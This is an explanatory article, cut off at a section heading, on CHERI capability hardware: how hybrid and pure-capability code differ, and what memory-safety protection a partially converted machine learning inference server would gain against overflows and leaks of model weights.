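# Hybrid and Pure-Capability CHERI: What Partial Adoption Protects on a Machine Learning Host

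## What do "hybrid" and "pure-capability" mean on a CHERI processor?

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) extends processor instruction sets. It replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities, which are bounded references that software cannot forge. SRI International and the University of Cambridge have developed it over about fifteen years, and Arm, Microsoft and Google have built versions of it or helped to standardise it. It mainly targets memory-safety bugs, which are errors in C or C++ programs that let attackers read or overwrite memory that should be inaccessible to them.

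A server that runs a large AI model relies on millions of lines of C and C++, much of it old, in the operating system kernel, the device drivers and the libraries that feed the graphics processors (GPUs). The model's weights, which are its learned parameters, pass through the same machine. If such servers had CHERI processors, their owners would probably recompile only some of this code for CHERI. The protection they gained would depend on how the recompiled code and the remaining code share a processor.

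### A buffer overflow and the check that would stop it

Suppose a C program reserves a 16-byte buffer for a user's name and stores a pointer, the 8-byte address of some other data, directly after it. The program then copies a 24-byte name from a request without checking its length. The first 16 bytes fill the buffer and the last 8 overwrite the pointer, so the sender chooses the address the program reads when it next uses that pointer.

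A conventional processor cannot detect this, because it treats an address as an ordinary integer and can use the copied bytes as an address. The memory-management unit (MMU), the hardware that keeps processes apart, controls access only by whole pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, and the buffer and the pointer are both in a page that the program may write. *CheriABI* (Davis, Watson and colleagues, 2019) traces large classes of vulnerability to this coarseness.

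A capability carries its own limits with it. On a 64-bit machine it occupies 128 bits of memory, twice the size of an ordinary pointer, plus one hidden bit. Half of the 128 bits is a plain 64-bit address. The rest is metadata, which Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to CHERI*, divide as follows:

- The bounds are the lowest address the capability covers (*base*) and the address just past the highest (*top*). An access to address *A* passes only if *base* ≤ *A* < *top*, and the hardware applies this to every byte of the access.
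- The permissions determine whether the holder may read, write or execute the memory, and whether it may load or store further capabilities there.
- The object type shows whether the capability is sealed. Software can pass a sealed capability around but cannot alter it or reach memory through it. Programmers use sealing mostly to build compartments, parts of a program confined to the memory that their own capabilities reach.

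Two 64-bit bounds would not fit into 64 bits of metadata, so the hardware stores them in a compressed form that resembles floating point. In the 64-bit format that RISC-V International (2024) specifies for RISC-V, an open instruction set, bounds are exact to the byte for objects under 4 KiB. Above that size, an object between 2<sup>k</sup> and 2<sup>k+1</sup> bytes long needs bounds on multiples of 2<sup>k−9</sup> bytes. For example, a block of weights a little over 1 GiB long (*k* = 30) would have to start and end on multiples of 2 MiB. The memory allocator pads such a block and keeps other data out of the padding, so the looser bounds never include neighbouring data.

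The hidden bit is the tag, which marks a stored value as a valid capability. Each aligned 16-byte stretch of memory has one, and no program can address it. Software can never set a tag to one directly. A tag stays set only when a capability instruction copies or modifies a valid capability in a permitted way. An ordinary write to any of the 16 bytes clears it. If a program tries to access memory through an untagged value, the processor raises an exception.

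On a CHERI machine, the copy in the overflow above would go through a capability whose bounds cover 16 bytes, and the processor would stop it at the seventeenth. If another bug let the attacker overwrite the stored pointer, the write would clear the pointer's tag, and the program would fault the next time it used the pointer, rather than read from an address the attacker chose.

All of this depends on the architecture preventing a program from making itself a wider capability. Bounds and permissions can shrink but never grow, a rule called monotonicity. At power-on the processor gives the firmware root capabilities that cover all of memory. Every later capability is derived from these, through the boot loader, the hypervisor and the operating system to the application, and each of them can narrow what it passes on. Watson, Moore and colleagues add that, over a whole execution, the set of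 capabilities that running code can reach cannot increase until control passes to another protection domain. Unsealing and exception handling are the controlled exceptions. The main properties have machine-checked proofs for CHERI-MIPS, the original research architecture.

Bounds and tags don't prevent one common class of bug, the use of memory after it has been freed. Old capabilities to a freed block keep their tags, so a stale one could reach whatever the allocator puts there next. CHERI systems handle this in software, with some hardware help. They quarantine freed memory, sweep through the program's memory to revoke stale capabilities, and only then reuse the freed blocks. According to the *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (Watson, Richardson and colleagues, 2020), CheriBSD, the CHERI research fork of the FreeBSD operating system, does this for the heaps of its pure-capability programs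 but not yet inside its kernel.

### One load instruction, checked two ways

A capability must authorise every memory access on a CHERI processor, including those made by legacy code compiled for plain integer addresses. Two special registers hold the capabilities that legacy code uses. The program counter capability (PCC) limits which instructions the processor may fetch, and the default data capability (DDC) authorises any load or store that supplies only an integer address.

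The RISC-V instruction `lw a0, 8(a1)` loads four bytes starting 8 bytes past the address in register `a1`. In legacy code, `a1` holds an integer, say 0x5000. The processor checks that the PCC permits it to fetch the instruction, then adds 8 to get 0x5008. It then checks the DDC, which must have its tag set, grant permission to read, and cover the four bytes from 0x5008 to 0x500B. The processor does not check where the number 0x5000 came from.

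Pure-capability code contains the same instruction, but there `a1` holds a full capability. The processor adds 8 to the capability's address and checks its tag, read permission and bounds, without using the DDC. If `a1` pointed to an 8-byte object at 0x5000, the load would fail because 0x5008 is just past the end, whereas the legacy version would have read the neighbouring object.

A mode bit in the PCC decides which reading applies, and a jump to a capability with the other setting switches modes. The designers used a mode bit because the instruction set has too little encoding space left for a second set of load and store instructions, according to RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan*.

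For legacy code, then, everything depends on how much the DDC covers. An unmodified program may use any part of its address space, and the simplest way to keep it working is a DDC that spans the whole of it. The check still happens on every load and it always passes, except where the MMU would have refused anyway. The 24-byte name overflows the 16-byte buffer as before. The pointer after it is an integer with no tag to lose, and the program follows it wherever the attacker directs. The binary runs unmodified, and an exploit written for it would probably run unmodified too. (An operating system can also give legacy code a narrower DDC, which fences the program in as a block without protecting its parts from one another.)

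### CheriABI, a process with no usable DDC

If every pointer in a program is a capability, the program never needs the DDC, so the operating system can take it away. Davis, Watson and colleagues did this in CheriABI, the pure-capability process environment of CheriBSD. ABI stands for application binary interface, the set of conventions on data sizes, register use and system calls that separately compiled code must share.

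CheriABI sets the DDC to null, so every instruction that tries to use an integer address fails. Code in the process can write to the DDC register, but it can only install a capability it already holds, so it gains no new authority.

The process instead has many narrow capabilities. When a program starts, the kernel divides the capability that covers user memory into one for each mapped object: code, data, stack and arguments. The run-time linker narrows these to individual global variables, the compiler narrows them to objects on the stack, and `malloc` returns a capability bounded to the block it allocates. Pointers that the programmer never sees, such as return addresses and the pointers in the tables that C++ uses to find methods, are also capabilities.

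System calls needed the same treatment. A kernel normally has access to all of memory, so if a program asks it to fill a buffer and overstates the buffer's length, the kernel will overflow the buffer. In CheriABI, the program passes a capability with the request and the kernel writes only through that capability, so the buffer's bounds apply to the kernel too. CheriABI also drops some older interfaces. Davis (2026), in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*, reports that it drops `sbrk`, which grows a program's data area in place, because a region that keeps growing does not fit with bounded references.

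The approach works at the scale of a whole operating system. The 2019 version covered nearly 800 UNIX programs, more than 200 libraries and the PostgreSQL database, and CheriBSD now has over 10,000 packages that make full use of CHERI.

CheriBSD also runs legacy processes next to CheriABI ones. Legacy processes pass plain integers to the kernel, which has to construct a capability from each one using the process's own DDC. If the call includes a length, the kernel sets matching bounds. If it doesn't, as with a text string of unknown length, the capability gets the full bounds of the DDC. Davis says this best-effort approach gives some protection against kernel bugs, but that the kernel often has to trust what the program supplied.

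### Hybrid C and the two binary interfaces

Hybrid C is a dialect between legacy and pure-capability code, in which pointers are integers unless the programmer marks them with the qualifier `__capability`. For example, `char * __capability buf` declares a bounded, tagged reference, while a plain `char *buf` in the same file declares an 8-byte integer whose use the processor checks against the DDC. In the early CheriBSD work with this dialect, the compiler's own implied pointers, including return addresses, also stayed integers. A programmer can therefore protect one sensitive buffer while an overflow elsewhere in the program can still redirect the program's control flow.

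The merit of hybrid C is that it can link with existing binaries, which pure-capability code cannot. A small structure of two pointers shows why:

`struct request { char *name; char *path; };`

The structure takes 16 bytes when compiled as legacy code, with `path` at byte 8, and 32 bytes when compiled as pure-capability code, with `path` at byte 16. A legacy library that receives the pure-capability version will read byte 8 for `path` and treat the bounds and permissions of `name` as an address. A pure-capability function that receives the legacy version will read byte 16, past the structure's end, and get either a value with no valid tag or a bounds fault. Somebody has to write a translation layer for each such crossing, and that layer has to assign bounds to legacy pointers, which are bare integers without any.

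| | Legacy code | Hybrid code | Pure-capability code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer size on a 64-bit machine | 8 bytes | 8 bytes, or 16 if marked | 16 bytes |
| Authority for a load | DDC | DDC, or the marked pointer's own capability | The pointer's own capability |
| Return addresses and other implied pointers | Integers | Integers | Capabilities |
| Direct linking with legacy libraries | Yes | Yes, through unmarked pointers | No |
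| State of the DDC | Must be usable | Must be usable | Can be null |

CHERI's developers now discourage hybrid C, and the 2025 revision of their programming guide lists this among its changes. In the guide, Watson and colleagues write that hybrid machine code provides "little or no memory protection" and advise against using it generally. They have used it mainly in systems software that bridges pure-capability and legacy code.

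### Other things that people call hybrid

"Hybrid" has at least two other uses in the CHERI literature that are easy to confuse with the dialect. Davis and colleagues apply it to a running process on CheriBSD whose pointers are integers by default and whose DDC is usable, as opposed to a CheriABI process. RISC-V International defines it even more loosely, as software that uses integer addresses or capabilities for its memory accesses.

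The other use of "hybrid" describes the whole design. Watson and colleagues call CHERI a hybrid capability architecture in their introduction because it combines capabilities with the MMU, virtual memory and the C language, all of which a system designed from scratch could have omitted. CheriBSD is still hybrid in this sense even with every program recompiled, so calling CHERI "hybrid" does not indicate how well a particular machine is protected. "Mixed deployment" is the clearer term for a machine on which some components are pure-capability and others are legacy or hybrid code.

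The designers wanted to allow mixed deployments because earlier attempts at pointer protection had mostly failed on compatibility. Davis and colleagues list the usual problems: large changes to existing code, dependence on a special operating system, no support for dynamically linked libraries, no protection for the kernel, and large slowdowns. A processor that ran only new code would have met the same resistance, and developing for it would have been hard without the compilers and browsers that developers rely on. Although CHERI requires less change than those earlier systems, some programs still take a long time to convert. The Chromium web browser took about 18 person-months to get basically working, and Davis calls continued support for legacy binaries "imperative" for that reason.

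Because of this compatibility, a machine with a CHERI processor can run its old software correctly and be no safer than before. Whether that is temporary or permanent depends on the software, and partly on what the chips allow.

### Hybrid support in the RISC-V specification, and the hardware of late 2026

On RISC-V, support for legacy code is optional. The base CHERI instruction set, RVY, has only capability mode. The Zyhybrid extension adds the DDC, the mode bit and the integer-address mode, and RISC-V International notes that people usually call chips with it "CHERI Hybrid" and chips without it "CHERI purecap". A purecap chip cannot natively run an unmodified legacy binary. The operator of a machine learning host who depends on GPU libraries that the vendor supplies only as legacy binaries would therefore need a chip with Zyhybrid. An operator who could recompile everything might prefer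 a chip without it, because no code on that chip could fall back on a wide DDC.

The Zyhybrid extension is still part of the draft standard. The release notes *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1* describe a substantial rewrite of the hybrid chapter that keeps the same functions and adds an appendix on intended use. Zyhybrid also appears in the notes for the August draft, *Release with small clarifications following v0.9.9-ar20260707* (2026). The specification had not been ratified by then. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* (2026), which runs to late August, shows no vote to freeze or ratify CHERI, but it does show a 20–0 vote in favour of giving the CHERI task group another year.

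Compiler support for the hybrid dialect looks less certain. LLVM, the compiler project that CHERI's tools build on, began accepting RVY into its main version this year. The first batch, LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026), contains only instructions that behave the same in both modes. In January, Richardson (2026), in *[RISC-V][RVY] Add a DataLayout component for CHERI capabilities*, wrote of revisiting a design choice "if we ever upstream hybrid support". If LLVM never adds that support, old binaries would still run, because they do not need a new compiler, but the bridging code between old and new would be harder to maintain.

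The most capable CHERI machine that people can use is Arm's Morello, a research prototype from a limited production run. It supports both hybrid and pure-capability code and runs a large software stack that includes CheriBSD and Chromium. Davis reported early in 2026 that several 64-bit RISC-V designs were close to manufacture, but expected the first of them to be low-end, where software as large as Chromium may make little sense. *CVA6 CHERI Performance* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a CHERI version of the open CVA6 core that can now issue two instructions at once. The non-profit lowRISC is also building an open compute subsystem called CHERI Mocha, which Orensanz Martinez (2026) presented in March.

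The only commercial CHERI chips so far are microcontrollers. The CHERIoT project, which adapts CHERI to small embedded devices, released version 1.0 of its specification in November 2025. CHERIoT (2025) reported at the time that the first ICENI chips, made by the British company SCI Semiconductor, were on their way back from the factory. SCI raised £5 million in September 2026 to scale up production, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). The ICENI chips are 32-bit parts for embedded products and could not host a GPU.

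Nobody sells a CHERI server processor. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that CHERI is used mainly in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots, mostly on reprogrammable chips, prototype silicon or early microcontrollers. Finney's *CHERI Adoption Study* (2026) lists a lack of silicon, including chips that can run Linux, first among its interim obstacles. As of 2019, Watson, Moore and colleagues had only sketched how CHERI might fit the 64-bit x86 architecture, which many servers use. Evidence about mixed deployments therefore comes from Morello, simulators and research cores, and applying it to a machine learning host takes some extrapolation.

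## What can go wrong when legacy and pure-capability code share a process?

CHERI's designers expected legacy and pure-capability code to run inside the same process. In *CHERI*, Watson, Woodruff and colleagues (2015) sketch a legacy download program, Fetch, that calls a pure-capability version of the compression library zlib. A small wrapper translates arguments between the two binary interfaces. An operator who recompiled only one risky component of a server would get a similar arrangement.

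The legacy code in such a process would probably have a full-range DDC. In the 2015 version of CheriBSD, the first thread of a process starts with a DDC and a PCC that cover the whole user address space.

### An inference server with mixed code

Suppose an inference server, a program that runs a model for its users, keeps three things in one process. A pure-capability parser reads the files that users upload, a legacy library decompresses them, and a 1 GiB buffer holds the model's weights. The legacy library runs with a full-range DDC. Both kinds of code take memory from the same heap, so their data can lie side by side:

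| Addresses | Contents | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| 0x10000–0x1003F | 64-byte buffer for a file's title | Parser |
| 0x10040–0x1004F | Stored capability to the weights | Pure-capability server code |
| 0x20000–0x2003F | 64-byte buffer for decompressed output | Legacy library |
| 0x20040–0x20047 | User number that decides whose saved files the server opens | Pure-capability server code |
| 0x40000000–0x7FFFFFFF | Weights | Pure-capability server code |

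**An overflow in the parser.** An attacker uploads a file with an 80-byte title, and the parser copies the title without checking its length. The copy goes through a capability that covers only the title buffer, so the processor stops it at 0x10040. The server probably crashes, which gives the attacker a denial of service. The DDC does cover 0x10040, but pure-capability code does not use it.

This outcome depends on the allocator setting tight bounds. Richardson (2020), in *Complete spatial safety for C and C++ using CHERI capabilities*, notes that some programs take one large region from the operating system and hand out pieces of it themselves. Unless someone adapts such an allocator, its pointers carry the bounds of the whole region. Richardson had to look for these allocators by hand and may have missed some. If the parser used an unadapted one, the overflow would reach the stored capability.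 Overflows from one field of a structure into the next can also get through, because CHERI compilers narrow bounds to single fields only opportunistically, as Watson and colleagues note in their programming guide.

The legacy library has the same kind of bug, and a file decompresses to 72 bytes instead of 64. The last eight bytes overwrite the user number at 0x20040. The processor checks each store against the full-range DDC, so every store passes. The server later reads the overwritten user number through a valid capability and opens another user's files.

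Capability bounds don't restrict a number that selects a user or switches off a check. By overwriting one, the attacker gains some control over what the pure-capability code does without corrupting any of its pointers. If the overwritten value had been a length, the server might have run past the end of a buffer, and the bounds of its own capability would have stopped it.

**A legacy write over a stored capability.** A worse bug in the library might let the attacker choose where to write. Suppose they choose 0x10040, which holds the capability to the weights. The DDC allows the write, but because it is an ordinary write, the hardware clears the capability's tag. The tag stays clear even if the attacker writes all 16 bytes and they exactly match a valid capability.

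The attacker can't exploit a race either, because the hardware updates a capability and its tag together. If another thread stores a genuine capability at the same moment as the attacker's write, no thread can see the attacker's bytes with the genuine tag. The server faults when it next uses the pointer, so the attack again causes only a crash.

**A legacy read of the weights.** Now suppose the attacker can make the library copy from any address they choose into its output, which the server sends back to them. They choose 0x40000000, where the weights are stored. The DDC covers that address too, so the load succeeds. Even if the server's own capability to the weights has tight bounds, they don't stop the load, because the library doesn't use that capability. Reading changes neither data nor tags, so nothing faults afterwards. At 4,096 bytes per request, the attacker would need 262,144 requests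 to collect the whole gigabyte.

The library could reach the weights even though it was never passed a pointer to them, because running code can access any memory reachable through the capabilities in its registers, and the DDC is one of those registers.

### An attacker who runs code in the legacy part

In all four cases so far, the attacker has only fed bad data to existing code. But return addresses in legacy code are plain integers, so an overflow on the library's stack can also redirect execution. The attacker can then chain together fragments of existing code, and perhaps load new code if they can get an executable page for it. With a full-range PCC and DDC, only the MMU's page permissions limit what the attacker can do.

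An attacker who can run instructions of their choice on a chip with hybrid support can do much more than one with a stray write, because they can also use the capability instructions. They can copy the DDC into a general-purpose register and narrow it to 0x40000000–0x7FFFFFFF, which gives them a tagged capability to the weights. This does not violate monotonicity, since the DDC already covered the weights. If the DDC permits storing capabilities, they can also put one of their own at 0x10040 with its tag intact, and the server will use it without a fault. If the DDC permits loading capabilities, they can take the ones the server has stored.

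An attacker may also be able to use the parser's code. An integer jump changes the address in the PCC but should not change the mode bit. If the legacy PCC covers the parser, the attacker can jump into the middle of it and run its loads and stores in integer mode, where the processor checks them against the DDC instead of the parser's bounds.

The attacker can still not go beyond the DDC, the PCC and whatever capabilities those lead to, and the page tables keep them inside the process for as long as the kernel holds. Watson, Woodruff and colleagues assumed from the start that attackers might inject code. Their compartments are meant to contain it anyway, because containment rests on the capabilities that the code starts with and does not depend on which instructions it runs. A full-range DDC leaves nothing inside the process to contain. (Whether an operator can give legacy code something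 smaller is the subject of the next section.)

Software still cannot forge capabilities when legacy and pure-capability code share a process. This helps considerably against ordinary memory bugs, because a corrupted pointer causes a crash instead of a hijack. However, the secrecy and integrity of data within the DDC's range are no longer guaranteed. Converting the parser stops attackers from getting in through its bugs, but a bug in the legacy library exposes as much as it did before, so the weights would still depend on the legacy code even if it made up only a tenth of the process.

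### Wrappers, and where bounds go missing

Whenever a call crosses between the parser and the library, a wrapper has to convert the pointers. Converting a pure-capability pointer for legacy code is easy because the wrapper passes on only the address. A capability to the 64-byte buffer at 0x20000 becomes the number 0x20000, which does not include the buffer's size.

In the other direction, the wrapper has to make a capability from a number. Suppose the library calls a pure-capability function to compute the checksum of 64 bytes at 0x20000. The wrapper starts from a wider capability, typically the DDC, and sets its address to 0x20000 and its length to 64. The hardware then enforces those bounds, but the length came from legacy code. If an overflow had changed it to 6,400, the wrapper would have made an equally valid capability to 6,400 bytes, and the checksum function would have read the neighbouring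 data without failing any checks.

Some arguments, such as text strings, come without a length. The wrapper has to measure the data itself or use the DDC's full bounds, as CheriBSD's kernel does for strings from legacy programs. Structures that contain pointers are harder to handle. The wrapper has to convert each pointer, and unless it copies the structure first, another thread in the library can change a pointer after the wrapper has checked it.

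Capability bounds are coarser for very large buffers (multiples of 2 MiB for a block a little over 1 GiB), and a legacy allocator would not pad the buffers to fit. Suppose the library had allocated the weights buffer itself, at 0x40001000, with a length of 1 GiB plus 4 KiB. The draft standard from RISC-V International has one instruction that clears the tag if it can't set the bounds exactly, and another that rounds them outwards. With the rounding instruction, the capability would run from 0x40000000 to 0x80200000 and include almost 2 MiB of whatever lies after the buffer. RISC-V International has also drafted an instruction that rounds the length down, intended for sharing buffers across trust domains, but has left it out of the package for version 1.0.

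In the RISC-V design, the same registers hold integers and capabilities. A legacy function saves its caller's registers with ordinary 8-byte stores and restores them with ordinary loads, which lose a capability's metadata and tag. If the parser had left a capability in one of those registers, it would get back a bare integer and fault on the next use. The wrapper should therefore save such capabilities itself. It should also clear the registers before the call, since code that an attacker runs inside the library could otherwise use any capabilities left in them. For the same reason, the kernel in the 2015 system clears every register that does not carry an argument when control enters a compartment.

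Copying causes a milder version of this failure. A legacy copy routine copies the bytes of a structure but not the tags of the capabilities in it. So does any routine that uses RISC-V's vector instructions, because vector registers have no tags in the current draft. The program crashes later, perhaps far from the copy, which makes debugging harder but gives the attacker no new access.

### Conversions that the compiler adds

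Wrappers are visible in the source code, but early CHERI compilers also silently converted pointers relative to the DDC when a hybrid C program assigned a plain pointer to a marked one, or the reverse. Richardson found that converting a pointer to the other type and back did not always restore its original value, for example when the pointer came from code with a different DDC.

One pointer-conversion bug involved the constant that tells a UNIX system to ignore a signal, which is a pointer with the value 1. The conversion instruction returned null for any value without a tag, so the 1 became 0, which means "use the default action" in that interface. Richardson made the compiler warn about implicit conversions and added an explicit cast for each direction.

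The architecture has since removed one source of confusion, which was that legacy code's integers were offsets from the start of the DDC. If the DDC began at 0x20000, the number 0x40 meant 0x20040. Codasip's *Lets make a standard for CHERI RISC V* (2024) lists the removal of this offsetting among the changes in version 9 of the CHERI architecture. The integer is now the address, but converting it to a capability still requires a source of authority, and the DDC is the obvious one.

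Casting integers to pointers can also cause bugs in pure-capability programs. C programmers sometimes cast a constant to a pointer, either to reach a device at a fixed address or to use the constant as a marker. The compiler originally turned these constants into valid capabilities derived from the DDC inside functions, but into untagged values in global variables. A lock in the Qt application framework used the constant 2 to mean "locked for writing". After optimisation, one copy of the constant had a tag and the other did not, so a comparison between them failed and the program tried to read memory at address 2.

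Richardson changed the compiler to always produce an untagged value. The change matters most in a mixed process, because the old behaviour would have produced a working pointer with a full-range DDC, rather than the useless one it produced with a null DDC. A programmer who needs a pointer to a fixed address now has to derive it by hand from a capability that covers that address, and under time pressure may pick the widest one available.

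### Callbacks and confused deputies

Many libraries accept a callback, a function to call when work finishes, together with a context pointer that the library stores and later hands back. A legacy library has 8 bytes for the context pointer, but a capability needs 16 bytes and a tag. The wrapper can instead keep the capability in a table and give the library its index. An overflow in the library might then change index 3 to index 4, and the server would get back a valid capability to the wrong object. The wrapper can easily check that entry 4 exists, but to check that it is the right entry, it would have to record which request each entry belongs to.

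Function pointers from the legacy side are more dangerous. The wrapper has to turn an integer into an executable capability. If it derives that capability from a PCC that covers the whole program, it will produce a valid jump target for any address an attacker has written into the pointer. A safer wrapper would accept only addresses on a list of known entry points.

In the *confused deputy* problem, a trusted component uses its own authority on behalf of a caller that lacks it. Suppose the server has a pure-capability function that sends a buffer to the user, and the library calls it with the address 0x40000000 and a length of 4,096. If the wrapper builds the capability from the server's authority, the function sends the user a page of weights, and every check passes because the capability is valid.

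This hardly matters with a full-range DDC, because the library could have read the page itself. But if someone has narrowed the DDC to exclude the weights, the wrapper would restore the library's access to them.

Two pure-capability components can avoid this as CheriABI's system calls do, by having the called function use only the capability that the caller passed. A legacy caller has no capability to pass, so the nearest substitute is for the wrapper to derive every capability from the caller's own DDC, as CheriBSD's kernel does for legacy processes. A request for memory that the caller could not reach would then fail.

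### How close is the analogy with cross-language attacks?

There seems to be little published work on attacks against mixed CHERI processes. The closest evidence comes from programs that combine Rust, whose compiler enforces memory safety, with C or C++. In *Cross-Language Attacks*, Mergendahl, Burow and Okhravi (2022) studied such programs when both sides have some protection. They assumed that the C++ side had control-flow integrity (CFI), which checks that an indirect jump or call goes to a permitted target before the processor follows it.

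Control-flow integrity (CFI) is meant to stop an attacker who has corrupted memory from taking over execution. Rust is meant to prevent the corruption itself, so it does not check its function pointers before calling them. In a program that mixes Rust with CFI-protected C++, an attacker can corrupt one of Rust's function pointers from the C++ code, which CFI does not prevent, and take over execution when Rust calls it, without failing a check in either language. Mergendahl and colleagues conclude that such programs have "the security of their weakest constituent language".

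They wrote working examples of several variants:

- Rust passes C++ a pointer to a three-element array that has a function pointer directly after it. The C++ code writes a fourth element, and Rust calls the result.
- C++ code overwrites the stored length of a Rust vector with 128. Rust then reads far past the vector's end without complaint, because it checks the index against the false length.
- C++ code frees a block that Rust still owns. Rust goes on using it, and later frees it again.
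- Rust asks C++ for a callback and calls whatever address comes back.

To see how common the opportunities for such attacks were, Mergendahl and colleagues counted calls between languages in a build of Firefox. They found 12,118 places where Rust code called another language, and C or C++ accounted for about 53% of the calls into Rust functions. These are rough counts from a debug build, and the team did not try to exploit the calls. They cite earlier work by Papaevripides and colleagues, who built a complete attack of this kind on Firefox.

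As in a process that mixes C++ and Rust, legacy code in a mixed CHERI process can write to the pure-capability code's memory. But most of the Rust examples would go differently if pure-capability code replaced the Rust. The overwritten function pointer would have lost its tag, so calling it would fault. The false vector length would not help much, because Rust's checks rely on numbers in ordinary memory that C++ can alter, whereas CHERI keeps the real bounds in the capability, where an ordinary write cannot change them without clearing the tag.

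The freed block is at best partly protected. If the allocator revokes old capabilities before it reuses memory, the server faults when it uses its stale pointer instead of reaching the new data. But revocation finds capabilities by their tags, and the legacy library's pointers have none. A stale pointer in the library would still work and could read or overwrite whatever the allocator put there next.

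The callback attack carries over fully if the wrapper makes a valid capability out of any integer it receives. Attacks on plain data, like the one on the user number, also carry over, as does everything an attacker can do by running code in the legacy part. The analogy is therefore good for data and wrappers but poor for pointers that stay on the pure-capability side.

Mergendahl and colleagues also make the stronger claim that rewriting part of a program in a safe language can leave the whole less secure than before, because the rewritten part no longer has CFI checks. This applies less to CHERI, since pure-capability code checks the tag on every jump target and conversion removes no such check. However, the new wrappers hold wide authority, and a badly written one could introduce a vulnerability that the all-legacy program didn't have.

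Legacy code could also lose a defence on CHERI hardware. RISC-V International's draft lists the Zicfiss extension as currently incompatible with CHERI. Zicfiss provides shadow stacks, which are protected second copies of return addresses. Until a compatible version of Zicfiss exists, a legacy library that relied on shadow stacks might be easier to hijack on a CHERI chip than on a conventional one.

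The main defence Mergendahl and colleagues propose is to prevent each language's code from accessing the other's memory. They think running each language in a separate process is probably impractical and would prefer isolation within one process. For data the languages have to share, they consider tagged hardware, including CHERI, promising. In later work, *SafeFFI* (2025) covers efficient software checks where safe Rust meets unsafe code, and *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) applies capabilities to the same kind of program.

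### When a few marked pointers are enough

CHERI's developers advise against hybrid code for general use, but it can be worthwhile at a single, well-chosen interface. If the operator has the source code of the decompression library but cannot convert all of it, they could mark just the output pointer, as `char * __capability out`, and give it bounds of 0x20000 to 0x20040. The 72-byte overflow would then fault at the 65th byte, protecting the user number from that bug. This might take a few dozen changed lines.

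This works only if every write that the attacker can influence goes through the marked pointer. If the library converts it to a plain pointer to pass it to an older helper function, the helper's writes go through the DDC again. The approach suits narrow interfaces where untrusted data arrives through one or two arguments.

An operating system kernel has this kind of interface. CheriBSD's kernel was the largest hybrid C program that Richardson's group compiled at the time. If a kernel marks the pointers it receives from user programs and reaches user memory only through them, a bug is less likely to make the kernel treat a user address as one of its own.

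Guarding a secret is harder than guarding an interface. A marked pointer to the weights limits what the program can do *through that pointer*. The library's loads from 0x40000000 do not use it, so they succeed as before. For selective marking to keep a secret from the rest of the process, at least four conditions have to hold:

- The secret lies outside the DDC's range, and no other capability that the unmarked code holds covers it.
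- The unmarked code cannot pick up the capability that leads to the secret. If that capability is in memory that the DDC covers, the DDC must not permit loading capabilities. (Reading its bytes as plain data is harmless.) Wrappers also have to clear it from registers.
- Nothing copies the secret into ordinary memory, for example into a log or a temporary buffer.
- The attacker cannot take control of the code that uses the secret. Return addresses in hybrid code may be integers, so this code should be pure-capability, and the rest of the program should be able to enter it only at fixed points. A sealed capability to its entry point would allow that.

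A signing key that one short routine uses could probably meet all four. The weights could too, if only pure-capability code touched them. But if the legacy library has to read the weights, it must have access to them, and marking pointers elsewhere in the program will not protect them from it.

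## Can legacy code be confined to a bounded region of memory?

The decompression library in the example server does not need the weights, and it could read them only because its DDC covered the whole address space. If trusted code narrows the DDC and the PCC just before calling the library, the library can load, store and fetch instructions only within one region of memory. The library's binary does not have to change, because the processor already checks every integer address against the DDC. This region is usually called a *hybrid compartment*, and it requires a chip with hybrid support.

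### One call into a confined library

Suppose the server reserves 256 MiB for the library, from 0x80000000 to 0x8FFFFFFF, just above the weights. It loads the library's code into the first 1 MiB and gives it a private stack, a private heap and its own copy of the C library. If the C library were shared, `malloc` would return buffers outside the region, and the confined library would fault on them. The server then derives two capabilities from the one the kernel returned for the 256 MiB. An executable one covers the code and will become the PCC, and a read-write one covers the whole region and will become the DDC.

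The server enters the library through a gate, a short piece of trusted code. The gate saves the server's registers and clears those that carry no arguments. It copies the compressed file into the region, because the library cannot read the server's heap. Then it switches to the library's stack, installs the narrow DDC and jumps through the narrow PCC. The PCC's mode bit puts the processor into integer mode. The library cannot widen the DDC, because it holds no capability that reaches outside the region.

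The library occasionally needs something from outside its region, such as the time or a file, so the gate gives it a sealed capability to a fixed entry point in the server. When the library jumps to that entry point, the server's code runs with its own authority and decides whether to grant the request. In practice an adapted C library makes the jump, so the rest of the legacy code does not have to handle capabilities. To avoid acting as a confused deputy, the server should use the library's DDC to derive capabilities for any addresses in the request.

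A narrow DDC does not stop the library from calling the kernel directly, and the kernel could open a file or map new memory for it. Sartakov, Vilanova and colleagues (2022) prevented this in *CAP-VMs* by having the kernel ignore direct system calls from confined code. Their compartments, called cVMs, must send every request through a trusted monitor, which offers about 40 calls.

When the library finishes, it returns through another sealed capability, and the gate restores the server's stack and registers. The server then reads the output through a capability whose bounds it set itself.

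### What a bug in the library can still damage

The library's code is no safer than before. The 72-byte overflow still corrupts whatever lies next to the output buffer, because both are within the DDC's bounds. But the user number and the weights are now outside those bounds, so a stray access to either one faults.

An attacker who takes over the library gets access to everything in its region. They could copy files that other users upload later and retrieve the copies in the output of their own request. Wiping and reloading the region between users would prevent this, but it takes time. The attacker could also stop the library from returning, or make it return false results, such as a wrong length, so the server has to check the results.

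The attacker can use capability instructions too, but needs a capability to start from. According to the security analysis by Sartakov and colleagues, a cVM contains only a few sealed capabilities and perhaps some to buffers that another cVM is sharing with it. The attacker can't unseal the sealed ones, and the others give access only to the shared data. This argument holds only if the outer code never leaves a wider, unsealed capability where the confined code can reach it.

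Ruchlejmer (2024) points out in *Secure Rewind and Discard on Arm Morello* that a fault caught by the hardware still stops the whole program by default. One malicious upload could therefore disconnect every user. Ruchlejmer's prototype saves a checkpoint before it enters risky code. If the processor raises a fault there, the prototype discards that code's memory and resumes from the checkpoint. An operator would probably want something similar around the decompression library.

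A hybrid compartment therefore confines the effects of a memory bug but does not make the legacy code memory-safe. It suits a library that handles hostile input and does not need the model weights, but not a GPU runtime, which has to read them.

### Sharing data without copying it

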